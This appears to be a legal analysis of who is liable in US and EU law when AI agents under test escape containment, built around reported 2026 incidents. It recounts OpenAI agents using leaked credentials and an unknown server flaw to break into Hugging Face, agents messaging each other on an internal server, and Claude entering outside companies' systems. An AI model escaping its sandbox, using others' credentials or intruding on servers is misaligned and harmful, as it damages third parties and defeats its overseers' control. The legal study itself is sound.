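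The more basic difficulty is that an AI agent is not an employee. An agency relationship requires two legal persons to agree to it, and an AI cannot legally agree to anything. An employer is also liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI has no legal duties to breach. *Operational Agency* adds that autonomy weakens the control and foreseeability that this kind of liability depends on. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls the result an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation benefits from an AI's actions but escapes liability for them.

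The point about control is less convincing when a developer is testing its own model. OpenAI chose the agents' task, tools and network connection, and its staff could have stopped the run that a monitoring tool flagged on 27 June. Few employers have that much control over an employee. The agents' lack of legal personhood is a bigger obstacle, and a trial judge would probably want a higher court or the legislature to address it.

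AB 316 might not stop a developer from arguing that its AI acted outside its duties. The Assembly privacy committee asked whether the owners of a rogue AI would argue this, but left the question open. The argument seems to be in substance the autonomy defence, which AB 316 bars. But a plaintiff who relies on the rule that employers are liable for their employees' acts normally has to prove that the act was within the scope of employment, so a developer could say that it was only disputing the plaintiff's case.

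Arbel and colleagues argue that making humans and companies pay will not be enough in the long run, because the people and companies responsible cannot watch every decision an agent makes and may be hard to find or unable to pay. They propose companies run by AIs and owned by humans. Each company would have its own assets, and victims could sue it. That would matter more to someone harmed by an untraceable agent than to Hugging Face, which knows who ran the agents.

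### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Two state bills, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833, 2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), would avoid the problem of personhood by applying human standards to the AI's conduct. Under both, a developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI caused an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if committed by "an adult human of sound mind". Both exclude defamation.

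If the wrong requires a state of mind, the court would ask what a person who did the same thing in similar circumstances would have been thinking. It would then presume that the AI met the requirement, unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer could not object that AIs have no mental states.

| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Any AI system |
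| Developer | Whoever first trained the model | Whoever trained the model or fine-tuned an existing one |
| Who could claim | Only those who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| No liability under the bill if a user or intermediary | intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
| Effect of the developer's defences | They defeat only the new strict liability | They also defeat claims under existing law |

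An intermediary is someone who fine-tuned the model, modified it or built software around it. Both bills give developers the same two defences. A developer would not be liable if its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same work, or if the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. Neither defence would help OpenAI much, since a competent human security tester does not break into a stranger's servers to find the answers.

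The comparison with a human would be harder to apply in Anthropic's case. Claude had been told that everything was a simulation, and a person who believed that would not intend to enter a real company's computers. A victim might instead have to argue that a careful person would have noticed the signs that the target was real.

Neither bill had got beyond committee by mid-June 2026. Assembly member Bores introduced A8833 in New York on 9 June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025) page lists it in the Assembly's science and technology committee, and LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A08833* showed no further progress a year later. Representative Carson and three colleagues introduced H8052 in Rhode Island on 27 February 2026, and it went to the House judiciary committee. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island 2026 Regular Session All Bills* showed no later action.

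Supporters want to close the gap in liability when an AI does harm that its user never intended. Senator Gu, who sponsored an earlier Rhode Island version with Carson, said that clear liability would encourage developers to take precautions (What's Up Newp, 2025). Rose (2026), a member of a local privacy group, told the House committee that an industry should not be protected from the courts just because it is new.

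The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H8052, arguing that it would impose strict liability. The coalition described the bill as protecting non-users, but the text is not limited to them, so the bill is broader than the coalition suggested. The bill is worse for victims than New York's in one respect, because a developer that proved one of the defences would also defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

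### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer runs a hacking test on its own unreleased model. The agent finds an unknown flaw, reaches the internet and uses a leaked password to enter a payroll company's server to look for the test's answers. It damages a database, and repairs cost $300,000. Two weeks earlier, the developer's staff had seen another agent get online and fixed only the flaw that agent had used.

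Without a special rule, the payroll company could sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer was careless, that this caused the damage and that the law compensates this kind of loss. The developer could dispute all of this and argue that the agent's decision was an independent cause. The developer would probably lose that argument, but the payroll company would have to pay to answer it. The payroll company could add a claim based on the employment rule, but a judge might not accept it.

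Under AB 316, the developer can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but the rest of the case stays the same. The payroll company's best evidence is then the earlier escape, which shows that the developer could have foreseen another. Without that evidence, the company might well lose. If the jury found the payroll company 20% responsible for the harm because it had left the password exposed, the company would recover $240,000.

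Under either bill, the court would first look at the agent's conduct, assuming the model was large enough for New York's to apply. A person who knowingly used a leaked password to enter someone else's server would be committing a crime, and the court would presume that the agent had the necessary intent. The payroll company would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

However, the developer in this example is also the user. Read literally, the New York bill would not apply if the developer, as user, could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, and the earlier escape suggests that it could have. The Rhode Island bill would not apply if the developer's negligence in running the test had caused the break-in. The payroll company would then have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim, so the new liability would be most useful against a developer that had no warning.

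A court might avoid this result by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, since the condition seems designed to protect developers from their customers' misconduct. The drafters could settle the question by adding a one-line definition of "user". As written, the bills suit cases where an agent goes wrong while a customer is using it better than they suit the intrusions of 2026, nearly all of which happened while developers were running their own models.

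## Would a negligence claim succeed?

Hugging Face could probably persuade a jury that OpenAI was careless, but a judge might reject the claim before trial. California negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, and the judge could decide that the cost of cleaning up after a break-in is purely financial. Much would depend on whether the court regarded the servers that the agents altered and Hugging Face rebuilt as damaged property.

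Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended the break-in or knew about it, which avoids the main difficulty with the hacking laws. The legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits against AI companies to be mostly about negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to make its developers liable without fault. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *AI liability enters the real world*, expects negligence to be the main issue in dispute wherever no contract allocates the risk.

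To win a negligence claim in California, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused injury and damages.

### Does a developer owe a duty to a stranger?

OpenAI can owe Hugging Face a duty of care without a contract between them. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They thought it plausible that a developer would be liable if researchers testing a model prompted it to create a computer worm, and the worm got through a hole in the company's containment and damaged machines around the world. Their example is close to what happened two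 years later.

Courts sometimes make exceptions to the duty of care for policy reasons. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to stop workers from taking COVID-19 home to their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the court feared an unmanageable number of claims. OpenAI could similarly argue that liability would discourage tests of what dangerous models can do.

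This argument is fairly weak. A duty of care would require a developer to contain its hacking tests, not to give them up, and only a few companies run such tests on the most capable models. OpenAI also created the risk itself, whereas the employer in *Kuciemba* faced a virus that was already widespread. A court would very likely find a duty, at least where the agents damaged property.

### Was OpenAI careless?

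A jury would ask how a reasonably careful developer would have acted, given what OpenAI knew or should have known in early July. The warnings are relevant to that question even if they do not prove intent.

OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warning signs involving Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face access token to search for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to set up a repository and a small web proxy on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between the 26 May events and the July attack, but agents had already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face when they lacked something they needed.

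OpenAI worked out much of this afterwards, so Hugging Face would have to show that staff saw it at the time or should have. Staff who responded to the alert on 27 June did see some of it. They found that agents in an ExploitGym run were leaving one another messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, and using the server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of these messages in early July, but that is a poor defence because the responders' knowledge counts as the company's.

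OpenAI has a better defence in what it did on 5 and 6 July, when it removed a shared password from new tests, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that "someone left the door open". But she wrote a month before OpenAI published its technical report, and by OpenAI's account the agents had to break through its security.

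But they broke it on the same server as before. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls OpenAI's conduct "nothing short of negligence". He points out that its security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. This is probably Hugging Face's best argument, although Williams is not giving a legal opinion. OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw it did not know about, but it could have watched the server more closely.

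The test required OpenAI to switch off the filters that block hacking tasks, but OpenAI could still have kept a monitor that only raised an alarm. It later ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

IANS quotes OpenAI as conceding that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report uses the words "could have", which is much further from admitting carelessness.

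Industry practice is less useful to a jury here than usual. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, but Calo notes that the norms for AI are still forming. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic and Meta also lost control of agents during tests, but this would not excuse it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

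A developer's own safety rules are also evidence, although they do not set the legal standard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability, its highest level. Models one level below needed safeguards before release. Hugging Face's lawyers would therefore want to know how OpenAI had rated its research model. If the model was below "Critical", OpenAI may have followed its own framework, and Hugging Face would have to argue that the framework's requirements were too weak.

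Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The hacking laws add little here, since a plaintiff who could prove the intent or knowledge they require would hardly need a negligence claim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so a break-in at one company is not the kind of harm it was designed to prevent.

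Hugging Face would have trouble using OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. After the attack, OpenAI cut the test environment's outbound connections and removed Artifactory from it. California does not let a plaintiff use such improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Hugging Face could still use them for another purpose, for instance to rebut a claim by OpenAI at trial that they had been impossible.

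### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. In his formula, a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose that completely isolating a hacking test would cost $200,000. Without isolation, an agent has a 5% chance of escaping and causing outsiders $10 million in losses, so the expected loss is $500,000. If isolation would remove the risk, a developer that skips it to save $200,000 is careless.

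The result depends heavily on how much isolation lowers the chance of an escape. With these figures, isolation is worth its cost if the reduction is more than two percentage points.

| Situation | Reduction in the chance of escape | Expected loss avoided | Careless not to spend $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent has ever escaped | From 1% to 0% | $100,000 | No |
| An agent recently reached the internet | From 5% to 0% | $500,000 | Yes |
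| Same warning, but the isolation is leaky | From 5% to 4% | $100,000 | No |

An earlier escape matters so much because it would lead a reasonable developer to assume that another was more likely. OpenAI would argue that its fixes had lowered that probability again. Hugging Face would reply that after two compromises of the same server in a few weeks, OpenAI had little reason to think it had found the last flaw.

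Leaving out a precaution is hardest to justify when it is cheap. If monitoring costs $30,000 and would stop half of all escapes, it avoids $250,000 in expected losses at the 5% risk. A monitor could have run alongside OpenAI's tests, so the company could have used one without the delay it might count as part of the burden, even if suspending the tests for a month would have cost millions.

The formula is also a problem for Anthropic, even though it had no comparable series of warnings. Its search in July quickly found cases going back to April, and a sample check in the spring might have cost very little. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs in real time and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Claude also reached the internet through an open connection, so Anthropic cannot point to an unknown software flaw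 as OpenAI can.

Nobody can say what the real probabilities were. California's standard jury instruction asks what a reasonably careful person would have done, and does not include the formula. Lawyers would use the formula to organise their expert evidence, and the experts would mostly disagree about the probability, P.

### Did the carelessness cause the break-in?

The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that causation may be the hardest part of an AI negligence case, because models are opaque and several people often act between an output and the harm. Hugging Face would find causation easier to prove than most plaintiffs would. The stolen credentials link OpenAI's agents to the attack, and Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. No customer or criminal was directing the agents, so OpenAI could not blame an intervening crime by a user.

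Hugging Face must also show that OpenAI's specific carelessness caused the break-in. If the carelessness was restarting the tests on 7 July, this is simple, because the attack would not have happened without them. If it was poor monitoring, Hugging Face must show that someone would have seen an alarm and acted in time. OpenAI could reply that an alarm might not have helped, since a tool did raise one on 27 June and the staff on call let the run continue. That argument would be uncomfortable for OpenAI, because it would be using one failure to defend another.

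The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, which makes this requirement hard to apply. Usually, though, only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, here a break-in by an escaped agent. A victim would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw or who would be harmed.

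This point could help Anthropic more in the case of the security company whose scanner ran Claude's malicious package, because Claude did not know the company existed. But anyone who publishes a malicious package can expect strangers to install it.

Foreseeability will be easier to prove in future cases. After Anthropic's disclosure in July, Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A developer whose agents escape in 2027 would find it hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

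### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss unless it results from injury to the plaintiff or damage to their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise discuss liability for physical harm and property damage, and the worm in their example damages property. The rule is a problem for the victims of 2026, whose losses were mostly financial.

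California's leading case arose from a gas leak that began in October 2015 at a well in the Aliso Canyon storage site near Los Angeles and lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court assumed that the gas company had been careless but unanimously rejected the businesses' claims because the leak had not damaged their property. The court could see no sensible limit on who could claim, because if a shop near the leak could, so could its suppliers and their suppliers.

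*Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) applied the rule between parties to a contract. Kwang Sheen lost his house and said his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change the terms of his loans. The court rejected his negligence claim because the claim arose from the loan contract, and the court did not want to use negligence law to rewrite what the parties had agreed.

*Sheen* could matter because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had presumably accepted its terms of use. OpenAI might argue that contract law governs any dispute about misuse of the site. Hugging Face has a good reply, since the duty not to damage another company's servers exists with or without a contract. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), a fraud case, and allowed claims based on a duty independent of the contract.

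The gas leak case is the bigger problem. Hugging Face could try to get around it by showing that the agents damaged its property. They changed a private code repository, and Hugging Face could not trust the affected machines until it had rebuilt them. A server is a physical object, and an owner who cannot safely use it has lost more than money. California law also recognises some intangible things as property, and in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) the Ninth Circuit held that these included a stolen internet domain name.

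OpenAI would reply that every machine still worked and that "rebuilding" meant reinstalling software. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that lost a database in a computer crash had suffered no "direct physical loss". The case concerned the wording of an insurance policy, so it does not settle what counts as damage in negligence, but a judge might well follow its reasoning. The agents also seem to have been careful. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agents made every destructive request to its cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result.

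Alternatively, Hugging Face could argue that it falls under California's exception allowing recovery of purely financial loss where the parties have a "special relationship". In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant in an airport sue for business it lost when a builder hired by the airport's owner finished late. But in the gas leak decision, the court explained that the plaintiff in such a case must be an intended beneficiary of the transaction that the defendant carried out badly, and OpenAI did not run its tests for Hugging Face's benefit. Customers of hacked companies have sometimes done better. In 2018, a federal judge in California let Yahoo users pursue a negligence claim, but they had entrusted their data to Yahoo.

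Hugging Face's more persuasive argument is that the reason for the rule does not apply to it. The court in the gas leak case was worried about an endless chain of claimants, but after an intrusion only those whose systems the agents entered could sue. Hugging Face is like a neighbour whose house the gas had damaged, while the shops are like companies that lost a day's work because Hugging Face was busy with repairs.

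A negligence claim would most likely succeed only in part. A court could reasonably treat the machines that the agents altered as damaged property, and award the cost of rebuilding them and other losses that followed from the damage, but not financial losses that didn't. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable, which ruined the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered the value of that metal and the profit it would have made on it, but nothing for the further batches it could not melt while the power was off.

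On this approach, the owners of accounts that the agents only read would recover nothing. The company whose database Claude entered is a mixed case, because Claude mostly copied data but also deleted a user's account.

A judge can apply the economic loss rule on a motion to dismiss, before Hugging Face has seen any internal messages about the June warnings. Its complaint would therefore need to describe the damage in detail, including which machines it had to take out of service and for how long.

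### The victim's own weak security

In California, a victim's carelessness reduces its award but does not defeat the claim. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), even a plaintiff who was mostly to blame can recover the share of its loss that was not its own fault.

OpenAI would find some material in Hugging Face's own publications for arguing that Hugging Face was careless. *Every credential was a read*, by Delinea, which sells access-control software, notes that Hugging Face disclosed mistakes in how it had assigned permissions. Hugging Face also improved its alerts after the attack so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack's timing suggests why it made this change. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, counts 7,677 of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions on Saturday 11 July and another 3,892 on the Sunday.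 A faster response might have prevented much of the harm, but the rule against using later repairs to prove carelessness would protect Hugging Face as well.

The smaller victims may have been more careless. Claude got into its targets through weak passwords and services that required no login. The program that OpenAI's agents took over on Modal was also open to anyone. Each of these owners skipped a basic, inexpensive precaution, so the cost-benefit test counts against them too.

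But a victim with weak security is not always legally at fault. Hugging Face is not to blame for a flaw that a reasonably careful company would have missed, and its users had exposed the passwords that the agents first picked up. Weak passwords are so common that a developer testing a hacking agent should expect it to find some, which makes the harm more foreseeable. A jury would probably reduce an award because of poor security but still put most of the blame on the company whose agent broke in.

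### Dividing the blame between developer and evaluator

Anthropic and Meta could both try to shift some blame to Irregular, as Meta has already done in public. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment".

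A jury could find both Irregular and Anthropic at fault. Irregular supplied the environment with the open connection and chose a fictional company name that matched a real website's address. Anthropic switched off Claude's usual safeguards, told it without checking that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could search. Anthropic also had the records that would have revealed the problem months earlier. Their contract might make one of them responsible for securing the connection, but it could not take away the victim's right to sue either company.

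Suppose a hacked company loses $500,000. The jury finds the developer 55% at fault, the evaluator 35%, and the victim 10% for using a weak password. The award is $450,000, of which the developer's share is $275,000 and the evaluator's is $175,000.

For financial losses, California makes each careless defendant liable for the whole award, so the victim could demand all $450,000 from the developer. The developer would then have to recover the evaluator's $175,000 share, and would bear that loss if the evaluator had gone bankrupt. A victim would therefore usually sue both companies but seek payment from the developer, and a developer that hires a small testing firm risks having to pay for the firm's mistakes.

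## Can a developer be liable without having been careless?

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the US, a victim might sue an AI developer under the strict liability rules for defective products or for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Neither rule is likely to help Hugging Face. A company is normally liable for a defective product only if it has supplied the product to someone, and OpenAI was still testing its research model. The rule on dangerous activities doesn't require the company to have supplied anything, but courts rarely extend it to new activities.

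### Is an AI model a product?

*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) says that for decades US law treated software as a service and left most disputes about it to contract law. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that few courts had ruled on whether software is a product, and that those courts usually seemed to decide it was not unless it was part of a physical object.

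The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued the company behind the app. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the claim continue. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's complaint concerned defects in the app itself rather than "ideas or expressions" within it.

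This limit would hardly affect a hacked company's claim. Hugging Face complains that agents ran commands on its servers, not that a model expressed something harmful.

But *Garcia* is only a trial judge's order on a motion to dismiss, and Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review her reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope".

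Judges in California have disagreed about whether product liability applies to social media. In 2023 a state judge held that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims against them. The same year, a federal judge compared some of the platforms' functions to tangible property and allowed product liability claims. In March 2026 a state jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence, not product liability, because the court had been unwilling to extend product liability (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

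The next important ruling may come from San Francisco, where a state court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The order only put the cases before one judge, so the title is weak support for McWaters and Stubblefield's inference that courts are willing to accept the theory. The litigation was still unfolding in late May, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A decision in these cases that ChatGPT is a product would be more useful to Hugging Face than *Garcia*, because it would come from a California court applying California law.

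### Defects and bystanders

A victim must also show that the product was defective. A model's ability to hack is not in itself a defect, any more than a knife is defective because it cuts. Hugging Face would have to identify a more specific flaw, such as a tendency to leave the assigned targets and use other people's passwords when blocked. It would call this a design defect, meaning a flaw in the developer's design that every copy of the model shares.

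In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test would help a hacked company a great deal, because the developer, which has the training records, would have to justify the design. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a version of the model trained to stay within its assignment, and this is close to requiring proof of negligence.

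People who never bought or used the product can also sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court let that vehicle's occupants sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

A pending case may test this rule on a chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state court suit over her death includes a strict liability claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's crime caused the death, but it would not have that argument against Hugging Face.

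### Had anyone supplied the model?

The bigger problem for the victims of 2026 is that nobody had sold the agent that broke in. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which established strict product liability in California, the court applied it to a manufacturer that places an article "on the market". Later cases extended the rule to companies that rent products out, but those companies were still supplying something to others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that mainly drove the attack.

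A court would probably reject a victim's argument that, because testing is one step in making a commercial product, the developer should bear the cost of accidents during testing. Product liability exists partly because buyers cannot check what they are buying, and partly because a seller can spread the cost of injuries across its customers through its prices. Neither reason applies very well to an accident in a company's own laboratory. The court would likely rule the same way even if customers could already use the model, because the developer was running its own copy with the usual safeguards off.

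A product claim would also weaken Hugging Face's case under the federal hacking law. That law bars claims for negligent design, and Hugging Face's best answer to the bar is that it is not complaining about a faulty product. US courts let plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, but OpenAI's lawyers would quote one against the other.

Product liability fits much better when the developer has released the agent. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The case of the travel firm's agent copying a rival's booking database is similar. The rival would be a bystander harmed by a product the developer had sold, and the parties would mainly dispute whether a model counts as a product and whether this one was defective. The rival would still have to show more than financial loss, because the economic loss rule applies to product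 claims too.

### Is testing a frontier model abnormally dangerous?

The law makes people who blast rock or keep wild animals pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts decide which activities belong in this category, and most use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, none of which is decisive alone. California courts call such activities "ultrahazardous", and a judge rather than a jury decides whether the label applies. For a hacking test on an unreleased model, the arguments might be as follows.

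| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or goods | OpenAI's agents broke their limits several times in two months | Anthropic first found three cases in 141,006 test runs |
| The harm is likely to be great | The next target could be a hospital | Known break-ins injured nobody |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Agents can find flaws that nobody knew about | The developer can disconnect the test from the internet |
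| The activity is uncommon | Few companies test models this capable | Security firms run automated attacks every day |
| The place is unsuitable | The test machines had a link to the internet | The tests took place on the developer's own systems |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Strangers bear risks they did not accept | Tests show developers and governments what models can do |

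Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the fullest case for applying this rule to AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier developers with people who blast dynamite near others or keep a pet tiger. The law makes such people pay for the harm they cause because even a careful person cannot make these activities safe. He thinks the same is true of training and deploying the most advanced models, whose behaviour developers cannot fully predict or control.

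His argument also rests on incentives. A developer collects the profits from a more capable model while strangers bear much of the risk, and liability makes the developer count that risk as its own cost. Negligence law does this only if the victim can identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a technology safe, there may be no such precaution. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could adopt strict liability themselves, or that state legislatures could tell them to.

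Developers' best reply to a strict liability claim is that reasonable care would have been enough to prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway wagon leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost about $981,000. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped the chemical. Someone's carelessness had apparently caused the leak, so he thought negligence law could deal with it.

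Anthropic could rely on this reasoning, since its agents got out through a connection that somebody should have closed. OpenAI's position is a little weaker because its agents used an unknown flaw, but OpenAI could also have disconnected the test. The stronger Hugging Face's evidence that OpenAI was careless, the harder it would be for Hugging Face to argue that care could not have prevented the attack.

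Hugging Face could try to avoid this by defining the activity more broadly, as Weil does, to cover building and releasing frontier models, which no precaution can make completely safe. But that activity has far more social value than a hacking test, and a court would find it hard to class developing a widely used technology with keeping tigers. A hacking test is more unusual but easier to make safe, so at least one important factor favours the developer under either definition.

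Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A visitor who trips over a tiger's water bowl, for example, must prove that the owner was negligent. Weil's argument is mainly about catastrophes, including human extinction, so a judge who accepted it might still exclude an ordinary break-in. Hugging Face would have a stronger case if it argued that hacking is the harm that makes a hacking test abnormally dangerous. But even Porcaro's essay *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), which discussed OpenAI's break-ins a week after the company disclosed them, called the data compromise reported so far "fairly benign".

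Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts are generally quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, but they think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, partly because so few companies develop it. They also note that courts usually stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. The rule therefore fits internal tests better than released products, the opposite of product liability. Even so, a trial judge in California would probably decline to apply it to a hacking test, and would have an easy reason to decline if the negligence claim looked strong.

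Legislatures could create strict liability directly, and several people have asked them to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to do so at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Other proposals would not cover most of the known intrusions. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) applies only to catastrophic harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

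### The AI LEAD Act

The main federal proposal on AI products is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September. It would settle the argument over whether AI software is a product by defining every AI system as one. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

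Some of the bill's provisions would help victims of AI intrusions. It would count financial and reputational injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle. It would also treat unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design, making it harder for a developer to argue that it never designed an agent to break in. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would also cover past harm if the victim sued after it became law, so it could apply to the intrusions of 2026.

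Hugging Face would still probably lose a strict liability claim. The defect must have existed "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed its research model. The definition of a developer includes a company that builds AI for its own use, but a claim against such a company must also meet this condition.

Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section's list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A court would probably follow that list, since it is the part that creates the right to sue. The company that had to rebuild its servers would then have no claim, although customers whose data an agent took would. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

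The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists two more senators who joined as sponsors in March 2026 but no votes. Drug and Device Law (2025), a blog by defence lawyers, criticised the bill for relying on findings about chatbot deaths before any court had found a company liable for one.

By 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley calls agents "a product", but the plan he described is not strict liability, because it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness but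 easier to prove than the intent that the federal hacking law requires. Hugging Face could use OpenAI's early warnings as evidence of recklessness.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether or not it is part of a physical object, a question American courts have not settled. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

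Claimants would also find it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. For an AI agent, that evidence could include the execution traces. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

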